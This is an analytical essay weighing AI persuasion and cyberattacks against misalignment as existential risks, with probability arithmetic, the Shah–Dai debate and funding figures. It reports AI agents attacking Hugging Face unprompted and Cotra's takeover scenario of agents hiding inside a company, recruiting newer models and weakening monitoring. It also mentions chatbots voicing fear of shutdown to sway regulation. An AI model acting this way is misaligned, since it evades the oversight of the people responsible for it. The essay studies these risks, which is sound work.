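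METR's investigation also had limits. It did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published findings, although METR says it would have disclosed any removal that affected its conclusions. There was so much material that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of it, even though agents running that model had taken part in the attack.

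Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, draws a much more alarming conclusion than OpenAI does. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she writes that, compared with the simple cheating of six months earlier, the incident feels more than halfway to an AI takeover. She thinks agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company within six months of August 2026. They could then recruit newer models and weaken monitoring while the company handed them more and more of its work. Once governments and armies depended on the same systems, the agents might be able to take power by force.

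Her first step looks plausible after July. The later steps are harder, because people would have to keep giving the agents computing power and responsibility for months or years without noticing anything wrong. The July agents went unnoticed for days at a time even though they crashed a server and filled it with messages, but the later steps would require agents to hide for far longer. Cotra replies that the July agents were hardly trying to be sneaky. "More than halfway" is also an impression, and the remaining part may be far more difficult than the part already completed.

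If she is right, the agents would take over by hacking, and they would do so because they have goals nobody intended. Better security would deny them one method and give people more time to notice, but it wouldn't change those goals. An agent that couldn't break into a system might still talk an employee into giving it access.

### Persuasion and society's judgement

Persuasion could also make it harder for people to deal with other dangers. *Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argues that AI will help ideologies win and keep converts. People will also use these tools on themselves to strengthen the beliefs they already hold. Rival groups then find it harder to agree on facts or trust each other, so governments get worse at noticing and solving problems, including the problem of controlling AI. A takeover becomes unavoidable before it happens, and poor judgement brings that point closer.

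In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, gives a reason to expect persuasive AI even if nobody sets out to build it. A company can train a model to be convincing by asking ordinary people whether it convinced them, but training it to give correct explanations is harder because experts have to check them. Customer feedback may therefore reward models that tell people what they want to hear. Barnes also imagines companies fighting regulation through popular companion chatbots that say they are afraid of being modified or shut down.

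In Barnes's worst cases, society either becomes a stable dictatorship or splits into groups too isolated from each other to cooperate. But persuasion has to get very strong before either happens, and it may have little time to do so before AI can carry out long-term plans for power. Barnes notes that a model can learn to persuade from conversations lasting minutes, while seeking power this way requires planning over months. Persuasion can change society in the meantime if several years separate the two abilities, but if they arrive together, it is just one of the tools available to a power-seeking AI. The large joint projects that agents ran in July 2026 suggest that the gap may be short.

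Kokotajlo himself expected progress to be slow and defences to improve too, and did not think judgement would decline massively overall. The 2024 and 2026 elections fit that forecast better than they fit Barnes' worst cases. But a slight decline could still matter if it came at a bad time. A parliament might get only one chance to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, and a few swayed votes could decide the outcome.

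### Compromised or isolated

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, worries that AI could make it unsafe to listen to other people's arguments, even if AI systems always did what their users wanted. Suppose a friend sends you a moving argument about how humanity should live. You can't tell whether he found a deep truth or an AI system wrote the argument to be irresistible. If you read such messages, you end up what Dai calls compromised, because somebody may be able to convert you to almost anything. If you refuse to read them, you end up what he calls isolated, because you lose the chance to learn from other people.

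Moral and philosophical beliefs are especially vulnerable to AI persuasion because there is no accepted test for them. If an AI system persuades a chemist of something false, she can discover the error by experiment, but no experiment can show how much the interests of future people should count.

Dai also fears that people will choose to make their opinions permanent. A devout man might ask his AI assistant to make sure he never loses his faith. His community might admire him for it, and others might then do the same to keep their standing. If enough powerful people did this, humanity might lock in its values before discovering that some of them were terrible, and nobody whose values were locked in would want to change them.

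An honest assistant could offer some protection by warning its user that an argument was one-sided and presenting the case against it. Dai replies that the opposing case might be just as manipulative. This objection is fair only for an AI far more persuasive than today's models, whose persuasive effects mostly fade within a year.

The least likely part of his story is that nearly everyone would do this and that it would last. A few thousand fanatics with unchangeable opinions would not destroy humanity's future. For that to happen, their children would also have to hold the same views, as would whoever controlled the laws, the armies and the AI systems. Religions and governments have tried hard for centuries to pass on their beliefs unchanged, and they have kept losing members of the next generation. AI could give them better tools, but we don't know whether those would be good enough.

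### Help with seizing power

A group trying to take over a country could use both hacking and persuasion. Coups usually depend on people who could refuse to take part. When hardliners tried to take control of the Soviet Union in August 1991, the attempt collapsed within three days, partly because soldiers would not storm the Russian parliament building. Persuasive AI might have won over some of those soldiers, and hackers could have silenced the opposition's radio stations and telephones.

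*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) focuses instead on the danger that AI systems could replace soldiers and officials while secretly obeying a small group. That group would no longer need to persuade anyone. Persuasion therefore matters most before AI can do those jobs, when a would-be dictator still needs human helpers.

A coup in one country is not an existential catastrophe, because dictators die, their allies betray them and foreign armies defeat them. AI could weaken these limits, since robot police don't mutiny and an AI system could keep enforcing a ruler's orders after his death. But the regime would also have to overcome or outlast every other country, including those with nuclear weapons. That would take an enormous technological lead, which persuasion alone is unlikely to provide.

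### Gradual routes

An event may contribute to an existential catastrophe without directly causing it. In *The Precipice*, Ord's main example of such an existential risk factor is war between great powers, which would probably not end civilisation but could lead governments to build more dangerous weapons and stop cooperating against other threats. Ord guesses that existential risk over a century would be about a tenth lower if there were no chance of great-power war. Since he puts the total risk at one in six, great-power war accounts for more than one percentage point, more than he assigns to most of the individual threats he considers.

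*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) applies this idea to AI. It describes how existing technology may affect the balance of power between states, companies and citizens, and the information people receive. Either change could make nuclear war, a pandemic or dangerous AI harder to prevent. For example, a population that distrusts every official source may ignore good advice during an outbreak. The paper presents these connections as hypotheses and doesn't estimate how strong they are, so it can help identify neglected ways AI might contribute to a catastrophe but can't rank them.

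In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts "decisive" risk, where an event such as an AI takeover suddenly destroys humanity's prospects, with "accumulative" risk, where smaller harms build up. In her example, manipulation, insecure computer systems, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights reinforce each other. They leave society so fragile that a shock it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

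Cyberattacks and persuasion could lead to an existential catastrophe only if damage builds up faster than society repairs it. Suppose AI does three units of damage a year and society repairs a tenth of the total each year. The damage levels off at 30 units, where annual repair equals new damage, so a society that collapses at 50 units would survive. Doubling the annual damage or halving the repair rate to 5% would push the total towards 60, and society would collapse on the way. Cyberattacks mostly add damage. Persuasion could slow repair by making it harder for people to agree on what has gone wrong, which is a good reason not to judge it only by its measurable harm.

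Research on "polycrisis" looks at how damage spreads from one system to another. *Global Polycrisis* (Michael Lawrence, Thomas Homer-Dixon and colleagues, 2024) describes crises that share causes, set each other off or feed back into each other. For example, a cyberattack on payments might stop food deliveries, and the resulting riots might bring down a government in the middle of a pandemic. Several moderate disasters could therefore do far more harm together than the sum of what each would do alone. But the same connections let countries send each other food, money and vaccines. Between 2020 and 2022 the world had a pandemic, broken supply chains, a major war in Europe and high inflation. Millions of people died, but civilisation did not come close to permanent collapse.

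*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes a route to existential catastrophe that requires no attack or deception. Governments and companies look after people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI does most of this work, governments and companies lose that reason, and people's influence shrinks. Voters might try to stop this, but companies that had grown rich from AI could lobby their governments, while AI systems produced much of the culture and news that voters saw. The argument is weakest where it assumes that people who still have votes and legal rights would fail to use them in time.

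Persuasion could contribute to gradual disempowerment by making people comfortable with losing power, but preventing manipulation would leave the economic pressure towards disempowerment in place. This is a better reason to treat gradual disempowerment as a separate existential risk than to give persuasion a high priority.

### What a contributing cause is worth

All these routes are possible, but many other problems, such as bad schools, corruption and trade disputes, also make governments worse at handling emergencies, and nobody proposes to treat each of them as equal to extinction. A contributing cause deserves priority only in proportion to how much removing it would reduce existential risk.

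Suppose the risk of an existential catastrophe is 10% without AI persuasion and 11% with it, so persuasion adds one percentage point. Removing it would do about as much good as removing an independent threat with a 1% chance of ending civilisation, which would lower the total risk by 0.9 points because another catastrophe would sometimes have happened anyway. For extinction, one percentage point means 82 million expected deaths among people alive today, so a risk factor of this size would easily outrank any recorded direct harm from persuasion or cyberattacks.

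Only that one point counts towards persuasion, even if propaganda plays some part in all the other catastrophes. A project that reduced the effect of AI persuasion by a tenth would gain only a tenth of a point.

The value of removing a risk factor can also depend on progress in reducing other risks. If persuasion makes every other danger 10% more likely, it adds one percentage point to a risk of 10%. If better alignment and stronger treaties cut that risk to 1%, persuasion adds only 0.1 points. Someone very worried about loss of control therefore has more reason to worry about persuasion than someone who isn't, but also more reason to work on loss of control directly.

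Indirect effects can also be good. After the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI called a "warning shot", the company delayed some of its largest training runs and put more computing power into monitoring its agents. The attack may have reduced existential risk if other companies learned the same lesson. AI persuasion can also correct false beliefs, including those about AI. An estimate that includes only harmful effects will overstate the importance of cyberattacks and persuasion. Even people who agree on the method give estimates for persuasion that differ by more than a factor of ten.

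## Why a possible catastrophe can still get low priority

In late 2021, Rohin Shah and Wei Dai argued online about how the danger from AI persuasion compares with the danger from a failure of intent alignment. Intent alignment means getting an AI system to try to do what its user or developer wants. Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, accepted that persuasion was a plausible danger and worth attention, but he thought extra work on alignment would do about a hundred times as much good. Dai thought the two problems were much closer in importance.

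Shah said they disagreed mostly about which numbers to assign, and he gave reasons for his. Some of these reasons are much better than others, and most also affect how cyberattacks should rank.

### A hundred to one

Dai supposed, for the sake of argument, that failures of intent alignment have a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. On Shah's figures, persuasion would then have a 0.1% chance of causing one, and Shah confirmed that this was about right. Dai called this extreme. He considered alignment only one to five times as risky as persuasion, which would put the chance from persuasion between 2% and 10%.

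Shah and Dai may not have been estimating the same thing. Shah meant counterfactual risk, but Dai gave his ratio before Shah said so. Suppose AI persuasion is enough to ruin humanity in 2% of possible futures, but something else would have ruined it anyway in 19 out of 20 of those futures. Dai could then say 2% and Shah 0.1% without disagreeing about the facts.

Shah used three guesses to compare the value of work on alignment and on persuasion. The first was that, if people concerned about the long-term future did nothing, misalignment would be 100 times more likely than persuasion to cause an existential catastrophe. The others were that alignment work done in 2021 was 10 times more likely than persuasion work to target the right problem, because people knew so little about what future AI systems would be able to do and when, but also 10 times harder to produce. The two factors of 10 cancel,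 so these guesses make alignment work about 100 times as valuable.

Suppose a team can produce either one piece of alignment work or ten pieces of persuasion work in a year, and each piece that targets the right problem removes 1% of that problem's risk. Suppose also that the existential risk is 10% from misalignment and 0.1% from persuasion. If the alignment piece has a 50% chance of targeting the right problem and each persuasion piece has a 5% chance, a year on alignment cuts existential risk by 0.05 percentage points and a year on persuasion cuts it by 0.0005. The team produces ten times as many persuasion pieces, but each is a tenth as likely to target the right problem, so the ranking depends entirely on the relative size of the two risks. With Dai's ratio, alignment work would be worth only one to five times as much as persuasion work.

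Shah called these "very fake numbers". He also said if they had come out in favour of persuasion, he would probably have distrusted them and kept his opinion. That is reasonable if his opinion rests on considerations that are hard to express as numbers. But it means the figures only describe his ranking, and anyone else needs to look at the reasons behind them before accepting the ranking.

A low rank compared with alignment can still be a high rank compared with most other things. If the catastrophe were extinction, the expected deaths from a 0.1% chance would far exceed the deaths from all recorded cyberattacks. (Persuasion seems more likely to end in a lock-in than in extinction, so the comparison in deaths flatters it.)

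### How many things have to go wrong

Shah thought the case for worrying about persuasion was speculative and required several things to happen together. People would have to choose to use AI to be very persuasive rather than retire in luxury to small, inward-looking communities. AI would have to be better at persuading people than at protecting them from persuasion, or people would have to choose not to protect themselves. And the result would have to be bad enough to count as an existential catastrophe.

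He gave no probabilities for these steps. If each has a 1 in 10 chance of following from the ones before, the whole story has a 1 in 1,000 chance, which is Shah's figure. If each has a 30% chance, the whole story has a 2.7% chance, which is inside Dai's range. Two reasonable people could easily differ by that much on every step.

We know more about the steps now than Shah and Dai did in 2021. Political campaigns, fraudsters and foreign governments already use AI to persuade people, so the first step looks almost certain. The experiments with debaters and canvassers make the second look fairly likely too, since participants were poor at noticing when a model had told them something false. If these two steps have chances of 90% and 30%, the last must have a chance of about 1 in 270 to bring the total down to Shah's 0.1%. That is low but defensible, because the measured effects of persuasion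 mostly fade within a year, while a permanent catastrophe needs changes that spread to nearly everyone who matters and last for generations.

Shah and Dai argued partly about this last step, particularly Dai's fear that people would make their beliefs permanent to gain status. Shah replied that anyone who wants status has to keep up with what the group admires, and gave a shift from atheism to anti-racism as an example. Someone who had fixed his beliefs permanently would have lost out when the fashion changed. Dai thought that most people don't plan that far ahead and would copy whoever was gaining status at the time. Both kinds of behaviour are common, so neither man seems to have good reason to be very confident about the result.

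The case for worrying about alignment also depends on several things happening. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) divides this case into six claims about the period up to 2070. He gives each claim a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Claim | Probability if the earlier claims are true | Probability of all claims so far |
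|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI systems that plan, understand how power works and outperform the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use such systems | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some flawed systems seek power and do great damage, say more than $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
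| AI systems permanently take power from nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith described his total of about 5% as highly unstable, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. Small changes in his estimates for each step could account for this, because raising the average probability of six steps from about 61% to 68% doubles their product from 5% to 10%.

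Carlsmith's argument has twice as many steps as Shah's account of persuasion but gives a probability fifty times higher. Counting steps is therefore a poor way to judge a risk, because a long argument with strong steps can be more convincing than a short one with a very weak step.

### Errors from multiplying steps

Some critics think this way of estimating risk produces answers that are too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, calls the mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example is an August 2015 article in which the American forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican nominee. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall, but Trump won the nomination.

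Things with a 2% chance do happen, so one surprising result does not prove the forecast was bad. The better criticism is that a candidate who has survived three stages has turned out to be stronger than people thought, so his chance at the fourth should go up. People who list all the stages in advance tend to forget this. They also hesitate to give any stage a 95% chance, and they may overlook other ways to reach the same result.

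All of these mistakes could affect the estimate for persuasion. If AI turns out to be so persuasive that nobody can build a good defence against it, that would be a surprise, and we should reconsider how much damage persuasion can do. There may also be several routes to catastrophe. If five separate routes each have a 0.1% chance, the total is about 0.5%.

People can overestimate the probability of a detailed story when they don't multiply the probabilities of its parts. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. The second group's estimates were about three times as high, although a suspension that comes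 with an invasion can't be likelier than a suspension for any reason. Stories about AI propaganda ruining societies are full of plausible detail, so people are likely to overestimate their probability too.

Correcting for the multiple-stage fallacy would not necessarily bring the risk estimate for persuasion closer to the one for alignment either. If people underestimate every step by a tenth, a three-step estimate like Shah's should go up by about a third, but a six-step estimate like Carlsmith's should go up by more than three-quarters.

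### Room for only so many catastrophes

Shah also argued that persuasion was one of many comparable risks. He thought that if he talked to many people about their worries for as long as he had talked to Dai and others about persuasion, he would find 10 to 300 other risks that seemed about as large and as plausible. He reasoned that only one of them can be the problem whose solution would have saved us, so their probabilities of being that problem can't add up to more than 100%. With 10 equally likely risks, each probability can be at most 1 in 10, and with 300 it can be at most 1 in 300.

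Dai alone raised enough dangers in one conversation to suggest that such a list would grow quickly. Besides persuasion and permanent beliefs, he raised the possibility that AI systems would merge by averaging their owners' goals, so that anyone who could not state his goals precisely would have to join on bad terms or fall behind. He also worried that blackmailers would threaten to create vast numbers of suffering simulated minds, and that people would give in to threats from beings who might be simulating our world.

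But the argument alone cannot establish Shah's figure of 1 in 1,000. A ceiling of 1 in 300 is more than three times that figure, and a ceiling of 1 in 10 is a hundred times higher. Dai's whole range of 2% to 10% fits under the higher ceiling. Shah accepted that the true figure had to be well below the ceiling, because an existential catastrophe would be certain if the risks all reached it.

An estimate of the total risk gives a tighter limit. If the total is one in six, as Ord believes, and alignment accounts for 10 percentage points, about 6.7 points are left for everything else. Split equally, that gives each problem 0.67% if there are 10 and 0.02% if there are 300. The share falls to 0.1% when there are about 67. So crowding can produce a figure like Shah's, but only with a long list of problems and an estimate of total risk that others may reject.

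The count also depends on how problems are divided. Someone could split AI persuasion into propaganda, fraud, companion chatbots and religious manipulation, and make each look a quarter of the size. They could also split alignment into twenty ways that training might go wrong, so that each has to share the available room with nineteen others. Shah said that the crowding argument does not apply to alignment, but he did not explain why.

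The best explanation for counting many kinds of alignment failure as one problem is that one piece of research might fix them all. The same test should apply to persuasion. If AI systems that helped people reason carefully would deal with propaganda, permanent beliefs and most of Dai's other worries, these should be counted as one problem and assigned a larger share of the total risk. If each needs its own solution, Shah is right to count them separately.

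### Catastrophes that need several causes

The ceiling also assumes that solving one problem, and only that one, would have prevented each catastrophe. This is false when a catastrophe needs several things to go wrong together.

Suppose a parliament has one chance to ban the release of a dangerous model. AI propaganda sways a few votes, the ban fails, and the system escapes human control. Solving either alignment or persuasion would have prevented this. If events like these happen in 9% of futures, each problem has a counterfactual risk of 9%. The two figures add up to 18%, although the chance of such a catastrophe is only 9%.

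With twenty necessary causes, the figures would add up to 180%. Each figure is still correct, because it measures how much solving one problem would reduce the risk if the others stayed unsolved. But the probabilities now overlap, so their sum can exceed 100%, and three hundred problems could each have a counterfactual risk well above 1 in 300.

This gives a simple check on Shah's estimate. If alignment failures cause an existential catastrophe in 10% of futures, and more than one in a hundred of those catastrophes would not have happened without AI persuasion, then the counterfactual risk from persuasion is above 0.1%. Anyone who accepts Shah's figure has to believe that persuasion is almost never necessary for such a catastrophe.

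That is hard to believe. Governments will probably make a few decisions that matter greatly for AI safety, some by narrow margins, and companies with a lot of money at stake will try to influence them. If persuasion made the difference in one alignment catastrophe out of twenty, its counterfactual risk would be 0.5%, five times Shah's estimate. To reach the bottom of Dai's range, it would have to make the difference in one out of five. No evidence supports a share that high, and companies had plenty of ways to influence politicians before AI.

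A catastrophe adds much less to the priority of preventing AI persuasion if it could happen without persuasion. For example, an AI system might talk an employee into giving it access to a server, but a system that couldn't do this might hack its way in instead. In that case, preventing persuasion would change only how the system got access.

Cyberattacks are probably decisive more often than persuasion. A power-seeking AI system has to get control of computers, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face got it by hacking. If perfect computer security would prevent one alignment catastrophe in ten, cyberattacks have a counterfactual risk of at least one percentage point. But nobody knows the real share, and a company might give the system all the access it needs. Perfect security is also far beyond what a single team could achieve.

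When a catastrophe requires two causes, it makes sense to work on whichever is easier to remove. Shah guessed that persuasion work was ten times easier to produce than alignment work. This could make persuasion the better target for catastrophes that require both AI persuasion and misalignment, even though misalignment can also cause many catastrophes by itself.

### Catastrophes with more causes than they need

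Shah's strongest argument was about overdetermined catastrophes, where each of several causes would have been enough on its own. He thought that in many of the futures persuasion could ruin, society is terrible at coordinating. A society that could not agree on how to deal with manipulative AI would probably fail to deal with other dangers too, and one of those would destroy it even if the persuasion problem were solved.

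Suppose that AI persuasion and uncontrolled AI weapons are each enough to cause an existential catastrophe. Both happen in 3% of futures, and each happens alone in another 0.1%. The total risk is 3.2%.

| Which problems people solve | Remaining risk | Reduction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.2% | None |
| Persuasion only | 3.1% | 0.1 |
| AI weapons only | 3.1% | 0.1 |
| Both | 0% | 3.2 |

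Solving either persuasion or AI weapons alone gains 0.1 percentage points, but solving both gains 3.2 points, sixteen times the sum of the separate gains. A funder who looks at only one of the two problems may therefore decide that it is not worth the money.

Shah's definition is correct for someone who can solve only one problem and expects the other to remain. It gives the wrong answer for a government or large foundation that can pay for work on both, and for a small funder who expects others to make progress. If there is a 50% chance that somebody else will solve AI weapons, solving persuasion has a 50% chance of gaining 3.1 points and a 50% chance of gaining 0.1, which averages 1.6. By this reasoning, persuasion becomes more important as people get better at handling other problems.

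Shah's figure of 0.1% can come entirely from overdetermination. Suppose society is disastrously bad at coordinating in 10% of futures, and in those futures persuasion has a 10% chance of being enough to cause an existential catastrophe. Persuasion is then enough in 1% of all futures. But in 90% of those cases, other problems would be enough by themselves, so solving persuasion prevents a catastrophe in only 0.1% of all futures.

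Shah's argument is a good reason to rank persuasion below alignment, but it is an equally good reason to rank coordination far above persuasion and close to alignment. In the example, badly coordinated societies cause existential catastrophes in 9.1% of all futures. Helping societies to coordinate could therefore reduce the risk by up to 9.1 percentage points, nearly as much as solving alignment would.

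Dai was just as pessimistic about coordination but drew the opposite conclusion. When Shah suggested that laws and social norms could deal with some of these dangers, Dai replied that governments had failed at a much easier task during the Covid pandemic, which was to stockpile reusable high-filtration masks, post them to everyone at the start and require people to wear them. Dai took such failures as evidence that society would not handle persuasive AI either. He may well be right, but the worse society is at coordinating, the more likely another disaster would be even if somebody solved the problem of persuasive AI.

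### Whether alignment is different

Shah did not think overdetermination reduced the risk from alignment nearly as much, because he saw alignment as more of a direct technical challenge. A competent, well-governed society might fail to control a powerful AI system simply because the problem was very hard. If researchers solved it, that society would probably do well afterwards.

Alignment failure may warrant different treatment because, as Carlsmith describes, an AI system that seeks power might actively undermine the people who try to stop it, and do so more intelligently than they can respond. Nuclear contamination, by contrast, is hard to clean up but does not try to spread. An otherwise healthy society would have time to recover from most other accidents, but could lose everything to a single alignment failure because of this active resistance.

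But alignment is only partly a technical problem. Carlsmith lists competition between developers among the main factors that could lead people to deploy dangerous systems. OpenAI's decision to restart its tests before the Hugging Face attack, despite the warning signs, was also a failure of judgement and organisation. If half of all alignment catastrophes happen in societies that something else would have ruined anyway, the counterfactual risk from alignment falls from 10% to 5%, and Shah's ratio falls from 100 to 50. Overdetermination still affects persuasion more, but the difference is probably smaller than Shah assumed.

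### How sure one would have to be

Shah said he expected AI systems to be able to reason about philosophy as well as people do. Dai found this plausible but did not see how anyone could be confident enough of it to stop worrying about the opposite. The same doubt applies to Shah's 0.1% estimate for persuasion. That estimate may be the most likely to be correct, but someone who accepts it should also consider how bad things would be if Dai is right.

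One way to do this is to take a weighted average of the estimates. A ratio of three, in the middle of Dai's range, implies a persuasion risk of about 3.3%. Suppose a funder thinks there is an 80% chance that Shah's estimate is correct and a 20% chance that Dai's is. Her overall estimate is 0.8 × 0.1% plus 0.2 × 3.3%, or 0.74%. The ratio of alignment risk to persuasion risk then falls from 100 to about 13.5, even though she thinks Shah is probably right.

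| Chance that Dai's 3.3% is correct | Average risk from persuasion | Ratio to a 10% risk from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 100 |
| 5% | 0.26% | 38 |
| 20% | 0.74% | 14 |
| 50% | 1.7% | 6 |

To keep the ratio above 50, the funder would have to be about 97% sure that Shah was right. Few people should be that sure of anything about AI, and certainly not on the basis of numbers that Shah himself called fake. This is a good argument against treating persuasion as negligible because one's best guess is 0.1%.

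Almost nine-tenths of the 0.74% average comes from Dai's estimate, although it has only a fifth of the weight. If a funder also consulted someone who put the risk at zero, the average would change little, but a single person who put it at 50% would dominate the result. The most alarming opinion therefore has the most influence, which gives people an incentive to exaggerate.

Some forecasters prefer a geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the estimates and so gives extreme values less influence. With the same weights, it gives about 0.2% and a ratio of 50. This is reasonable for combining the guesses of several people who have looked at the same evidence. But if the funder believes there is a 20% chance the risk is 3.3%, then by the laws of probability, the overall risk is the ordinary average.

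Shah may already have done this averaging. If his 0.1% allows for the chance that Dai was right, counting Dai's opinion again would be a mistake. The alignment estimate should also be averaged in the same way. If the funder thinks there is an 80% chance that the alignment risk is 10% and a 20% chance that it is 50%, as some researchers believe, the average is 18%, and the ratio rises back to about 24.

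Alignment ranks above persuasion under all these assumptions, as long as Shah was right that persuasion work is ten times less likely to target the right problem. If both kinds of work were equally likely to do so, the ratio of 13.5 would fall to about 1.4, and a laboratory with forty staff would have good reason to assign many of them to persuasion. Given the uncertainty about the risk itself, the case for giving persuasion low priority depends heavily on whether anyone knows how to work on it yet.

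### Whether to trust the sums at all

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2011 that donors should not rank projects by explicit estimates of their expected value, because such a ranking ignores how reliable each estimate is. Two projects with the same estimated value get the same rank, even if one estimate is based on decades of research and the other is a wild guess.

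His remedy was to combine each estimate with what projects of that kind normally achieve, and to give an estimate less weight the more uncertain it is. Suppose most projects do about 1 unit of good per pound, give or take 1. A rough calculation gives 100 units for a new project, but it could easily be wrong by 100. The standard statistical formula weights each figure by one divided by the square of its typical error, so the calculation gets a ten-thousandth of the weight given to the figure for most projects, and the adjusted estimate is only 1.01. Another project, with a measured value of 5, give or take 1, has an adjusted estimate of 3, so it now ranks above the new project even though its original figure was twenty times smaller.

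For persuasion, this approach gives Dai's 3.3% much less weight than the simple average does. An alarming figure with little evidence behind it would move the final estimate only slightly. The approach would also stop people from gaining attention for a problem by describing its possible consequences in larger and vaguer terms.

But the adjustment requires an idea of what is normal, and nobody has one for existential catastrophes. Humanity's survival for about 300,000 years suggests that the normal risk in any century is tiny, but for nearly all of that time nobody could build nuclear weapons or machines that out-argue experts. The formula in the example also assumes that extremely valuable projects are almost impossible. A few projects, such as the eradication of smallpox, have done vastly more good than the average, and allowing for this would make the adjustment much less severe.

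Karnofsky's argument also applies to Shah's side of the comparison, because the 10% for alignment is a guess, and so are the probabilities for all six of Carlsmith's steps. AI agents have already attacked other organisations without being told to, so there is more evidence about alignment than about catastrophic persuasion, and the alignment estimate should probably shrink less. The estimate of direct damage from cyberattacks should shrink least, because companies and insurers have recorded actual losses for decades. A funder who follows Karnofsky will therefore spend more on protecting hospitals from hackers than Shah's or Dai's figures would suggest.

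Karnofsky did not conclude that donors should ignore speculative dangers, and he later helped run Open Philanthropy, which made large grants for AI safety. One of his complaints in 2011 was that ranking projects by rough estimates gives nobody a reason to find out more, since a vague project can look better than a closely studied one. The funder who gives Dai a 20% chance of being right might pay a few researchers to study whether AI persuasion can have permanent effects, for instance by following people who have relied on the same assistant for years. If they found that the risk was closer to 3.3% than to 0.1%, she could move more money then.

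## What extra work on each risk would achieve

How much a funder can achieve by spending on a risk depends on how dangerous the risk is, how much other people already spend on it, and how far extra spending would reduce it. Many charitable funders combine these three factors in the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework, which Holden Karnofsky first developed around 2013.

### How the framework works

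The careers charity 80,000 Hours turned the framework into a formula. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* multiplies three terms, which it calls scale, solvability and neglectedness:

(good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar) = good done ÷ extra dollar

The first term is importance, the second tractability and the third neglectedness. For example, if a disease kills 100,000 people, solving 1% of the problem saves 1,000 lives. If 10% more money would solve 2% of the problem, each extra 1% of money solves 0.2%. If current spending is $50 million, an extra $1 million is a 2% increase, which solves 0.4% of the problem and saves 400 lives.

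In practice, 80,000 Hours scores each term and adds the scores, with every two points representing a factor of ten. Its staff are reasonably confident that one problem should rank above another when the gap is at least four points, a factor of 100, and they treat three points or fewer as a close call. By that standard, Shah's hundred-to-one ratio between alignment and persuasion only just counts as a clear difference, and the ratio of 13.5 for the funder who gave Dai some credence is a close call.

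The formula is true by definition because the units cancel, but it is easy to misuse. *Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives the third term, neglectedness, too much weight. People tend to do the most useful work first, so low spending often means that the best projects are still available. But a field may be small because nobody knows how to make progress. Ageing causes almost two-thirds of the world's ill health, yet few researchers work on its causes, partly because many scientists think the problem is very hard.

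How pressing a problem looks also depends on how narrowly it is defined. Malaria looks more pressing than global health as a whole because it is an unusually promising part of it, so anyone who wants to promote a cause can define it narrowly and compare it with something broad. *Evaluation Frameworks* points out that the framework is only a stand-in for what the next piece of work would achieve. A funder who can measure that directly for a particular project should do so.

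### Who already spends what

The research firm Gartner forecast in September that organisations and individuals worldwide would spend $247.5 billion on information security in 2026 (Software Strategies Blog, 2026), up from $193 billion in 2024 (Gartner, 2025). These totals cover protection against every kind of attack, most of which would exist without AI. Gartner (2026) also expects a market of almost $4.8 billion in 2027 for "securing AI", but that money protects companies' own AI systems, so the figure is not a measure of defence against AI-enabled attacks.

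Nobody seems to publish a figure for total spending on AI persuasion risks. The closest figures are for countering misinformation and supporting the media, and many of those have fallen. In 2024 the United States earmarked $272 million of foreign aid for independent media and the free flow of information, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *How U.S. global aid cuts are hurting science journalism* (2026). About $150 million of that was for journalism, most of which was due to be cut from 2025.

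The American government has cut research as well. The National Science Foundation ended misinformation grants worth millions of dollars, according to Indicator. *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants* (2025) reports that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) cancelled at least a dozen projects on misinformation or conspiracy theories, and that the Pentagon slashed a social science programme. One researcher, Briony Swire-Thompson, studies why people believe false claims about cancer. The NIH told her to stop because her work was "research to influence the public's opinion", according to Science's *Trump’s team, often accused of spreading misinformation, slashes misinformation research* (2025).

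AISI staff have already run some of the largest persuasion experiments. Spending on work specifically on AI persuasion is perhaps $20 million a year, but this is a guess that could easily be wrong by a factor of five in either direction.

The figures for AI safety are better. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders whose expected donations for 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion, more than three times the total it records for 2025. Over half of the 2026 total comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $168 million for its technical safety, security and training work in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and more than $1 billion expected in 2026.

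Manifund's total is a sum of best guesses. It counts some money twice because one funder gives it to another, and it includes some that will go to neighbouring causes such as biosecurity. The OpenAI Foundation's expected $250 million is especially uncertain, since the foundation had published no list of its AI resilience grants by November. The total also leaves out AI companies' spending on their own safety teams and most government money. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026) gives running totals, not annual budgets, of $159 million for AISI and $74 million for ARIA, a British research agency.

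About 1,100 people worked at AI safety organisations in September 2025, some 600 on technical research and 500 on policy, forecasting and advocacy. This figure adds up staff estimates for 115 organisations, based mostly on their websites. It misses many university researchers who work on the same problems under other names. The field has probably expanded since then, because its funding has grown fast.

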